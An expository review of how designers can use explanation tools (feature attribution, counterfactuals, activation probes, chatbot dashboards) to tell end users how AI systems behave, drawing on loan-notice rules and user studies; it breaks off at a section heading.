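# Using model explanation tools to help designers tell users how an AI system behaves

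## Designers between the model and its users

An explanation tool is software that produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output, or of how the model tends to behave. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops most of these tools, have published hundreds of methods, used mostly by engineers and other researchers. End users, the people who use an AI product or are affected by its decisions but did not build it, hardly ever see the tools. They see a line of text, a chart or a warning whose content a designer chose. A designer here means anyone who decides what an AI product does and shows, including user-experience researchers and the people who write a chatbot's standing instructions. Designers could use explanation tools to find out how a model behaves and then tell end users. Whether those users end up better informed depends a good deal on what happens to the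 information between the tool and the user.

A lender in the United States might score car-loan applications with a machine-learning model and refuse an applicant whose score falls below the cut-off. A designer at the lender must then write the sentence that the applicant will read. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, limits what that sentence can say. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant and requires any reasons the lender gives to be specific. The designer cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, even though the score alone decided the outcome.

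### From the model to the letter

The reason in the letter passes from the model through an explanation tool and the designer to the applicant who reads it. Information can be lost or added at each of these four stages.

Some of what an applicant says is lost before anyone tries to explain the model's score. The model receives the application as a row of values (income, length of residence, age of the car), and anything without a column, such as the applicant's reason for moving house, cannot affect the score. The model also uses patterns from past borrowers, some of which are spurious correlations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations, reports that such correlations were among the reasons why organisations found explanations useful for their own engineers and held back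 from showing them to end users.

The explanation tool then turns the model's computation into something short enough to read. An explanation is therefore an approximation, and it loses information by definition, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The tool also adds a point of comparison, which is easier to overlook, because a score is only low relative to other people's scores. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, accepts more than one comparison group. A lender may pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or for all applicants.

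Suppose our applicant earned 10 points for length of residence and 8 for the age of the car. People who only just qualified average 22 and 18 on those factors, while all applicants average 25 and 28. The applicant's larger shortfall is in residence when compared with people who only just qualified (12 points to 10), but in the car's age when compared with all applicants (20 points to 15). Both rankings describe the model correctly, but the reason listed first depends on the choice of comparison group, which the applicant will never hear about.

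The designer decides which parts of the tool's output to show users and how to word them. A model may use dozens of inputs, but the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the designer has to leave out most of the output. The commentary also allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence", which is shorter but doesn't tell applicants that their time at an address was too short. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) divides the designer's problem into selecting a technique and translating its output, which was meant for engineers, for other kinds of users.

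Designers can also add things when they translate a tool's output. The CFPB publishes a sample refusal form with a checklist of common reasons, and a designer in a hurry can match the output to the nearest box. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gave the example of a model that refuses someone because of their profession and a lender that writes "insufficient projected income". The agency thought this would likely break the rule, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of future earnings. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the official commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

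The last addition comes from the applicant, who reads the explanation with a mental model already in mind, an idea of how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, distinguish a functional mental model (knowing what a system is for and how to use it) from a structural one (knowing how and why it works). They also note that a mental model, once formed, is hard to change, even when the person knows of evidence against it. An applicant who is sure that lenders care only about income may dismiss "length of residence" as a polite excuse. Another may conclude that one more year at the same address will get them approved, though nothing in the letter supports this.

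### The tools and their intended audience

Four kinds of tool matter most for this work. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output; for the loan, it would produce a ranked list with residence and the car near the top. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance that the model would have approved the same application with two more years at the address. Tools of a third kind search activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, for traces of a concept or of a step in the computation. Finally, a language model can produce an account of itself, either when a user asks why it gave an answer or in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before the final answer.

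Most model explanation tools were made for people who build or check models. Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues tabulate, five served machine-learning engineers and three served expert staff, including loan officers who read explanations of repayment predictions. None served the people whom the decisions were about. Bhatt and colleagues' interviews are old for the field, but *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches methods to audiences in much the same way. It pairs feature attribution with developers and with validators such as auditors, and pairs each tool that reads activations with one of those two groups. Counterfactual explanations are the only entry in its table also recommended for patients and customers.

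Their table leaves out the model's own explanation of its behavior, which differs from the other explanations because any end user can ask for it. Liao and Vaughan observed in 2023 that people were already asking chatbots for their reasons and taking the reply as the explanation. This can bypass the designer, leaving no one to check the explanation before the user reads it.

### Faithful and plausible

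An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. The loan rules include a clear example of each case.

If a model turns someone down for their profession, telling them the reason was "insufficient projected income" is plausible but unfaithful, and hardly anyone would question it. "Age of automobile" can be a faithful reason even though it seems implausible. Under the official commentary, a lender must disclose it if the scoring system used it, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A designer will be somewhat tempted to replace the strange true reason with a sensible false one, and applicants would probably rate the false one more highly.

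Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in high-stakes decisions. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their argument seems hard to refute, and if it is right, testing with users cannot establish faithfulness. That takes technical tests on the model, and even these have limits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so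 researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept degrees of faithfulness, because they think every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

The problem is most serious when a language model explains its own behavior. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human preferences may make such explanations less faithful, and that most evaluations of them measure only plausibility.

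An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly the ones that mattered to the model. When the model's output is right, the system highlights random content words; when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept right outputs more often and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

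### Liking, predicting and deciding

Studies with users measure whether people like an explanation, whether they can use it to predict what the system will do, and whether they make better decisions with it. These measures are easy to confuse.

Whether users like an explanation is the easiest thing to measure, usually with a rating scale. M. Kurdziolek's 2022 checklist for designers, in UXPA's *Explaining the Unexplainable*, lists satisfaction alongside understandability, utility and an appropriate degree of trust. But satisfaction is a poor substitute for the other three. Users in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reported satisfaction with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information.

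Asking users to predict an AI system's outputs tests their mental model of it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues gave 200 people line charts on which highlighting marked the stretch that a simulated AI had supposedly used to sort each chart into one of two classes. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then guessed the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback. The test measures understanding imperfectly, since some participants guessed well and then described the wrong rule.

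What counts as a better decision depends on who the end user is. For a refused loan applicant, a good decision might be to dispute a wrong entry in the file, or to wait before applying again. The standard measures were developed for people who make a decision after receiving advice from an AI, as a loan officer does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of this kind and separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Neither amounts to calibrated reliance (the review's term is "appropriate reliance"), which means accepting the AI's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

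Calibrated reliance has two parts. Agreement with correct advice is the share of correct AI answers that the user accepts. Error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects and replaces with the right one. Suppose an AI gives ten yes-or-no answers, six right and four wrong, and a team tests two designs for the explanation next to each answer. A user who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, because the only choices are yes and no.

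| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Error recovery | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Answers accepted, right or wrong | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A team that counted acceptances would choose design A, even though its users do no better than someone who accepts all ten answers unread and is right six times. They accept 83% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so they can barely tell the two apart. Users of design B accept 67% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. They reject one more right answer than users of design A, but also two more wrong ones.

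Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. If the AI improved but users' acceptance rates for right and for wrong answers stayed the same, the two designs would produce equally many correct decisions when the AI was right 75% of the time, and design A would produce more above that. At 75% accuracy or higher, though, users would make more correct decisions by accepting every answer than they would with either design.

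An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar. The AI was right in 75% of cases, which is the score people would have got by accepting every answer. They actually followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the plainest interface and 66.9% with the richest. With the richest interface, they were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

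Some studies don't report enough to reveal such a pattern. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some report only whether people with the AI outperform people without it, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The table also doesn't show whether the AI changed anybody's mind, because a user who would have answered yes anyway still counts as agreeing. To measure that, researchers ask for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the relevant cases. Users who start out wrong and get right advice can either switch or keep their first answer, and so can users who start out right and get wrong advice.

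## Arguments for and against showing users a model's workings

### The dashboard argument

*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) argues that chatbots need a small panel beside the conversation to show users the neural network's internal state in real time. Fuel gauges in cars and thermometers in ovens similarly help people use those machines more safely by showing what is going on inside. The paper argues that conversation alone is not enough, because a chatbot may have internal states that it cannot or will not describe.

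They would prioritize two kinds of reading. The user model is the network's representation of the person using it (not that person's mental model of the system). The system model is the network's representation of itself, such as whether it is producing fact or fiction. Their example of a user model comes from Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping one user pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine ones when she mentioned a dress. Such inferences are less visible in English, but they can matter just as much. For example, a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the system's advice was meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

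The readings can be useful even when they are unreliable. A Tesla's touchscreen shows the surrounding traffic, and at a stop light the cars on the screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a user who saw a chatbot's estimate of their age flicker between adult and child could correct it.

Viégas and Wattenberg called these ideas "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. They restated the case in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), after their laboratory had built a dashboard called TalkTuner. This time they put more weight on letting users change the readings as well as watch them. They still called the question of which internal states would help users "wide open".

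The argument assumes that networks contain readable models of their users and of themselves, and that people would be better off seeing simplified readings of those models. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true.

### Is there anything to read?

Researchers usually look for a user model with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something like the user's age from the network's activations. A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence of a user model, because the conversation itself may reveal the user's age. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets stricter conditions. A model inside a network is "learned" if an equally simple classifier could not extract it from the input, and "emergent" if the network's output does not already contain it. It is "causal" if changing it changes the output predictably.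 For example, researchers could make a network trained on Amazon reviews generate positive or negative text by fixing the value of a single neuron.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the probes behind TalkTuner against the first of these conditions. The probes had identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only short sequences of text from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether there is a user model. Garg's method can detect a gap between probes and a text classifier when one exists. On a set of translations, probes for whether a statement is true scored 97%, while the text classifier did no better than chance.

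The causal evidence is more promising. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) used about 27,000 real conversations and three open models. It both read and changed the models' internal representations of the user, and found that these representations governed when the models refused requests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the neurons behind inferences about users, but did so by having the model fill in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about each person. A model that has to output someone's gender must represent it somewhere, so this result shows little about conversations where gender never comes up.

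Researchers could test the first assumption by changing a network's representation of the user's age across many ordinary conversations. They would refute it if the replies stayed the same or changed in ways unrelated to age. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect unrelated changes. It proposes that networks' internal functions are often fractured and entangled, so that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. Li and colleagues themselves expect to find only local models in general-purpose systems, which work for some kinds of input. A dial showing the user's expertise might be meaningful for programming questions and meaningless in a conversation about divorce, but it would display a reading in both cases.

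### Would the readings help?

The second assumption is false if people who see true readings neither predict the chatbot's behaviour better nor make better decisions than people who see made-up readings or none. In 2023 Viégas and Wattenberg could offer only precedents, such as Google's notes on why a user sees an advertisement. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a December 2024 talk, Viégas reported that an initial user study suggested the dashboard could change people's mental models of AI, but this does not show that it improved them.

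The comparison with cars is also weaker than it seems. A driver understands speed, can check the speedometer against the road, and has a speed limit to compare it with. A user who reads that a chatbot estimates their education level as "high school" has no similar understanding, check or limit to rely on. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that there are no agreed limits for chatbots yet, and hope that dashboards will help people set them. They also accept that accurate readings can be unwelcome, as when a coding assistant displays its estimate of the programmer's skill.

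Evidence on other kinds of explanation is discouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points. The margins of error overlap, so most of the benefit may have been unrelated to the model's workings.

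### How explanations mislead

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, discuss unintended harm from explanations. In their main example, people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons, one only announced its actions, and one displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. The numbers didn't show why one action was better than another. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but still rated it more intelligent, and many thought they could act on the numbers later. Participants without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

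This is a problem for dashboards because the numbers were genuine, and a technical test of faithfulness would have found nothing wrong with them. Ehsan and Riedl add that such pitfalls can be seen only once people use an explanation, so a designer can't rule them out beforehand. They don't reject explanations, but want designs that make people stop and think, for example by asking what would have happened if the input had been different.

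Explanations can also mislead by design. A dark pattern is an interface that deliberately tricks users for someone else's benefit. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes hypothetical examples in explanations, each of which could consist entirely of true statements. A maps application might justify a route on the grounds that it passes shops the user has visited before. A recommendation might be described as "based on factors such as" a few harmless ones, leaving out the user's relationship status. A bank's system might show staff only those reasons for a credit decision that nobody could contest.

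Chromik and colleagues also point out that an honest designer faces much the same choices as a dishonest one. A model may have hundreds of inputs. Listing them all overwhelms people, while listing only a few distorts their mental models, and both are dark patterns. A user could not tell from the screen whether the designer was honest.

The third objection is more about the reader. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that people fill the gaps in a partial explanation with what they already know, then mistake the resulting story for the model's actual process. This is especially tempting with language models, because everyone has strong intuitions about language but the models don't process it as people do. For users to understand a model correctly, the explanation must be faithful and complete, and must either fit their mental model or change it.

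In a thought experiment, not backed by data, Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest that trusting users will accept faithful and unfaithful explanations alike. Sceptical users will resist unfaithful explanations but may also explain away faithful ones that don't match their expectations, so telling people to be more sceptical won't solve the problem.

This objection conflicts with the dashboard argument because it demands complete explanations. Viégas and Wattenberg think a few readings could be enough, whereas on the rationalization argument a few readings encourage people to make up the rest. Someone who sees "age: teenager" next to an oversimplified answer will probably assume the reading explains it, whether or not it had any effect. But Sevastjanova and El-Assady admit that complete explanations are not really available. They also propose a more modest remedy, which is to ask users questions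 to find out what they have understood and correct them where necessary.

### The designer's position

Designers can address several of these problems. People who work with users know which words users misread, and a small study might have shown that unlabelled numbers impress people. Designers can also replace a tool's jargon with words that users know.

Designers often can't check whether a tool is right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's point that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it applies to designers as well as users, and ordinary design practice may make the problem worse. For example, a team acting in good faith might test six wordings of a tool's output and keep the one that users trust most. If the tool was wrong about the model, each round of testing makes the error more convincing without exposing it.

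Designers' employers may also have commercial reasons to withhold explanations or make them misleading. Chromik and colleagues expect companies to see little point in paying for explanations that don't raise revenue, and to be reluctant to disclose reasoning that could hurt their reputation. Ehsan and Riedl worry about organisations that put growth and adoption first, and they class the results as dark patterns rather than unintended pitfalls. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that firms could combine explanations with psychological data about users to encourage unwarranted trust. Designers would be good at this because it draws on the same knowledge of users that they need to explain a system well.

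### What simplification costs

A more general objection is that no explanation short enough to read can be wholly faithful. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a version of this. They count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to compute the probability of every output the model might give. Leaving out some small terms, they show that for any input x and output y:

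−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability the AI gives to y, so the first term is small when the AI is good and y is the right answer. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces y from x, which measures how complex the answer is. If the right answers are complex and the AI is good, the explanation has to be long, and people can't take in very long explanations.

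The theorem matters more for long outputs, such as essays and images, than for a decision like our car loan. The loan output is yes or no, which a tiny program can produce, so the right-hand side is close to zero and the inequality permits a very short explanation. Even "refused, with certainty" would qualify, since the definition requires an explanation to reproduce the model's behaviour, not to give a reason for it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, even for loans, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input, though that input could be an application that nobody ever submits.

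Neither result shows that partial explanations are useless. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Guo and colleagues offer a way to find those parts by measuring how much an explanation improves a particular decision. They first calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about a case than with only the average odds. In their example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, the gain was about a quarter of the score achievable without that information. They then ask how much of the possible gain people already achieve unaided. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, which left room for help. When people judged whether a product review was positive, the explanations added little to what they had already worked out and changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points.

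By this standard, a refused applicant may need only one true reason that they can act on. This answers the argument from simplification well, but it is a weaker answer to Ehsan and Riedl, because the robot's numbers were also partial and true.

### Predictions that a study could test

Both sides accept that explanations will be partial. They disagree about what people do with a partial explanation, and experiments can measure that.

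Chromik and colleagues suggest comparing new explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation. To test a dashboard, researchers could show some users the true readings from their own conversation and others the readings from a stranger's. If Viégas and Wattenberg are right, only the true readings will help people predict the chatbot's replies and catch its mistakes. Based on the pitfalls argument, both groups will probably trust the chatbot more, and by similar amounts.

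Another study could make a reading flicker or become visibly wrong. The Tesla comparison implies that users would then check the replies more carefully. If the rationalization argument is right, many would find a reason for the change and check no more carefully than before.

Researchers could also change the activations to establish which readings affected a particular reply, then ask users what caused it. If Sevastjanova and El-Assady are right, users with a dashboard will attribute the reply to readings that had no effect on it. The dashboard would be worthwhile only if users gained more from the readings that did have an effect than they lost through such mistakes.

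Researchers would need a separate experiment to test how designers' incentives affect their explanations. They could give designers tool output that contains known errors, and reward half the designers for users' trust and the other half for the quality of users' decisions. Critics would expect the designers rewarded for trust to produce explanations that users like more but that lead to worse decisions. Viégas and Wattenberg make no prediction about this, but their proposal depends on the result, because the companies that build chatbots would probably choose which readings to show.

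## What designers ask of explanation tools and what they do with them

Explanations are more likely to help users if designers know what users want to ask and can interpret a tool's output. Researchers have interviewed designers about this and given them practical tasks, mostly in sessions of an hour or two.

### A bank of users' questions

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM. Nearly all worked on different products, mostly tools for professional analysis and decisions, such as managing a supply chain or reading medical images. The researchers worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer and wrote those questions on cards. Each practitioner first listed what their users asked about the AI, then went through the cards and said which questions they had heard from users or could imagine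 hearing. If there was time, they also ranked the cards by priority.

The cards covered nine categories of question. The table illustrates them with things that someone applying for the car loan might ask.

| Category | Example for the car loan |
|---|---|
| Input | Which past borrowers did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does the score mean, and what will the lender do with it? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong, and in what way? |
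| How | What does the model look at overall? |
| Why | Why did I get this score? |
| Why not | Why wasn't I approved, as I expected? |
| What if | What would happen if I asked for a smaller loan? |
| How to be that | What is the least I would have to change to be approved? |
| How to still be this | Now that I'm approved, how far could my income fall before the answer changed? |

Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to one product to be of general use. The other 24 covered topics that the existing methods had left out, such as how the system would change over time or what had happened to other people who used it. Liao and colleagues added these 24 to the bank and sketched a question-driven design process, in which a team chooses an explanation method only after finding out what its users ask.

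Practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest, and users of every product asked them, usually after a surprising result. The available tools were better for answering "why" than "why not". An interviewee who worked on a sales inventory product had tried LIME, a common feature attribution tool, which attributed a forecast of poor sales to an item's boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, but the list of contributions couldn't show this.

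Performance repeatedly came last, especially for users without a background in AI. Many practitioners hesitated to show accuracy figures, partly because a model may do worse on a customer's data than it did in testing. One called a 67% confidence score hard to use, because people don't attach percentages to what they say. This reluctance is a problem for calibrated reliance, which requires users to spot wrong answers. But the practitioners objected more to the numbers than to the topic, and thought users should learn what kinds of mistake to expect and whether the system was good enough for their purpose.

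Only three of the 170 questions were about counterfactuals, the one kind of explanation that Dhar and colleagues recommend for patients and customers. I would not read much into the low count, because most of these products served people at work, who have less reason than a refused applicant to ask what would have changed the result. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. After seeing the idea on the cards, practitioners thought of uses for it, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out several scenarios or helping a chatbot user learn how to rephrase a request.

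The practitioners also repeatedly brought up what the user would do next. If a shipment will be late because of the weather, a supply-chain manager can do nothing about it, but a smaller problem might take one phone call to fix. The manager needs to know the reason to choose between waiting and phoning. A designer of a clinical product said that doctors disliked systems that only explained their own rationale, because doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that choice.

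Some of the obstacles were unrelated to understanding the model. Companies wanted to protect proprietary data and avoid legal trouble, and doctors did not want explanations to interrupt their work. Explanations also sometimes exposed reasoning that users considered wrong or outdated, which put them off the product. A designer who has seen this happen has a reason to hide faithful explanations, even if they don't want to deceive anyone.

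### Designing around someone else's model

In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave a design problem to 17 designers, three researchers and three product managers. The participants had to imagine working for a social media platform whose users shared articles without understanding them. The platform had bought access to a model that summarises an article by picking out three of its sentences. Participants received the model's documentation and 20 articles with their summaries, then spent up to 25 minutes sketching a feature. They then received a list of harms that such summaries could cause.

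The situation was realistic. Twelve participants said that they or their teams often worked with models from other companies, so they couldn't simply ask the developers. In large companies, product managers had often decided what a feature would do before designers joined the project.

Participants wanted to understand the model partly so they could discard risky ideas. One designer read that the model did worse on some kinds of article and wondered whether it would summarise clickbait well and complicated reporting badly. If so, a feature that displayed the summaries might favour clickbait.

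Nine participants went further and made what the researchers call conditional designs, in which the feature behaves differently for different articles, such as summarising only long ones or hiding summaries in which the model had low confidence. To make such rules, a designer has to know when the model fails, and the documentation could not cover every case. One participant asked whether the model was better with factual articles, looked at some examples, and assumed that it should not summarise opinion pieces. This was a guess, though perhaps a wise one, and users would have experienced it as a fixed rule.

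Ten participants tried to tell end users about the model's limits but found it hard to condense the documentation to fit on a screen. One suggested a pop-up saying that the feature was still in preview, with a link to the documentation, which would leave users to work out the limits themselves. Participants also used what they had learned to argue with colleagues. After reading the list of harms, many questioned whether the platform should use the model at all.

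Participants brought up explanations most often when a summary looked odd. One asked if the model gave extra importance to numbers, reasoning that numbers would then appear more often in the summaries. Designers were trying to predict what the model would do with articles they had not seen. Feature attributions are poorly suited to this because each one explains a single output, and the designer has to guess how widely the pattern holds. Participants also asked for analyses of the model's outputs in general and of its performance on different types of article.

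Liao and colleagues compared six participants who had little experience of designing with AI with the other 17:

| | Less experienced (6) | More experienced (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped looking through several example summaries | 5 | 2 |
| Said they understood the model well | 3 | 2 |

The less experienced designers looked at less evidence and were more likely to think they understood the model. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers say they did not intend to establish one. If the pattern holds more widely, less experienced designers may be the least inclined to question a tool's output, even though they most need to.

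### Training a small model by hand

Designers can also learn about models by training their own. Feng and McDonald (2023), in *Addressing UX Practitioners' Challenges in Designing ML Applications*, asked 27 practitioners to use Teachable Machine, a free Google website for training image classifiers without writing code. The user uploads labelled pictures, waits less than 30 seconds for the model to train, and tries it on new pictures. Twenty of the participants had never designed anything with AI.

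In two-hour sessions, each participant designed a mobile app that would classify photographs of meals to help people understand their eating habits. The researchers supplied 300 food photographs with three sets of labels: healthy or unhealthy, menu course, and one of five food groups. Participants could train a model on each set of labels before choosing one and presenting a proposal of about ten slides.

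Hands-on testing showed designers how models go wrong. In a practice exercise with dog pictures, one participant saw a black and white corgi classified as a husky and began to think about how the choice of training pictures could bias a model. In the main task, many objected to the "healthy" and "unhealthy" labels because the model would learn somebody's opinion about food. They worried that an app trained mostly on Western meals might mark other cuisines as unhealthy.

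Participants learned as much from the training pictures as from the finished models, and one thought the pictures mattered more. Some of the photographs were dark or taken very close up, so several participants designed instructions for taking better pictures, including a warning in the camera view when the light was poor. These designs used what participants had learned about the model to advise users on what to do, without explaining how the model worked. It helped that the data consisted of a few hundred photographs, which participants could skim. The text used to train a language model is too large for that.

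For each photograph, Teachable Machine shows a bar for every class, with a percentage for the model's confidence in that class. Participants learned about the model from this display, but many took the percentage to be the share of the picture that belonged to the class. This is an easy mistake with food, because a plate can be part protein and part grain. When a photograph of an egg dish scored 100% for protein, one participant concluded that the model had failed to detect the other food in the picture.

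In 22 of the 27 proposals, the app displayed class percentages in some form, and 17 reproduced the bar chart itself. Feng and McDonald don't report how many of these designs relied on the misreading, but one participant who was unsure what the percentages meant described a design for each meaning. If they were confidence scores, the app would ask users to check the most likely class. If they were shares of the picture, it would chart the average make-up of the user's diet over time. The second design would misreport what someone had eaten even when the model's output was correct. Another participant, after learning the right meaning, wanted to focus on keeping users from making the same mistake.

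### What passes from designer to user

Feng and McDonald argue that when designers' tools explain a model, the benefits pass "downstream" to end users. Participants expected this. One said that knowing how the model worked would help in deciding what to show users and what to ask of them. Another wanted the tool to supply example sentences explaining its decisions, which could go into the app.

The study ended with the proposals and did not test the claim on users. It also did not test the earlier step, that explanations improve a designer's understanding, because Teachable Machine offered no explanations beyond the percentage bars. Participants were describing a feature they would have liked. The claim is plausible, but designers could pass misunderstandings on to users just as easily, and the bar charts suggest how that would happen.

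Designers also pass information to engineers and managers. Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, examined the slides from a study with the same task and a sample that matches in every reported detail. The participants are evidently the same 27 people, so the paper is a further analysis of their work rather than independent confirmation.

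In interviews, participants mentioned accuracy most often as something to tell colleagues, yet none of their presentations reported it directly. Most showed the percentage bars for individual photographs, which don't show how often the model is right. Teachable Machine could produce a table of accuracy for each class, but only from an "Advanced" menu. Several participants opened the menu, did not understand what they found, and left it out of their presentations.

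The designers were more hopeful about demonstrations. Some thought that training a simple model in front of colleagues would give everyone something concrete to discuss, and one wanted to test ideas privately before raising them with engineers. Their accounts of their jobs suggest why this appealed to them. One participant had designed a feature for a machine-learning team without being sure what the team had built or how it used AI.

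### When data scientists misread the tools

If designers struggle with tools made for other people, data scientists might do well with tools made for them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two widely used packages, SHAP and InterpretML. SHAP is a feature attribution tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. InterpretML builds a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so each contribution can have its own chart.

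The researchers first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as each explored a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The exercise contained six common problems, several of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts.

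The data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems on average, and only four of the 11 caught the one involving age. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the spike, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. Others trusted the tools because so many people used them.

In the second part, 197 people with machine learning experience answered an online survey about the same model and charts. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People who saw these altered charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for use.

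Some respondents interpreted nonsensical charts as if they made sense. One of those who saw rearranged charts explained that a married, white, college-educated person in full-time work would naturally have a high income. Respondents drew on stories like this when they described how they would persuade a customer to accept the model. This is the rationalization that Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn about, except that here the readers were specialists who were preparing to pass the result on.

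When Kaur and colleagues asked what the score on each chart meant, fewer than 6% of respondents could describe it accurately for any type of chart. Around half did not understand the charts at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

There is only indirect evidence that designers, who usually have less training, would do even worse. No group in the study consisted of designers, and even the least experienced respondents rated their experience with machine learning at least 3 out of 7. The link between experience and accuracy came from an exploratory analysis, and extending it to people outside that range is a guess.

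Designers also use the charts for different purposes than data scientists do. A data scientist in this study had to decide whether a model was sound, while a designer may only need to know which inputs to mention in a letter. Some designers can ask a data scientist what a score means, and someone who knows that a chart is outside their expertise may be more careful with it. But the inexperienced designers in *Designerly Understanding* were not noticeably cautious, and the percentage bars in Teachable Machine, which confused so many participants, are simpler than anything in SHAP. I suspect designers would misread these charts at least as often as data scientists do, but somebody would have to test it.

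Respondents read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found the work less demanding. The two packages explained different underlying models, so the charts may not account for all of the difference. Still, a team that chooses a more readable tool may avoid some mistakes without training anyone.

### Clinicians and AI experts want different information

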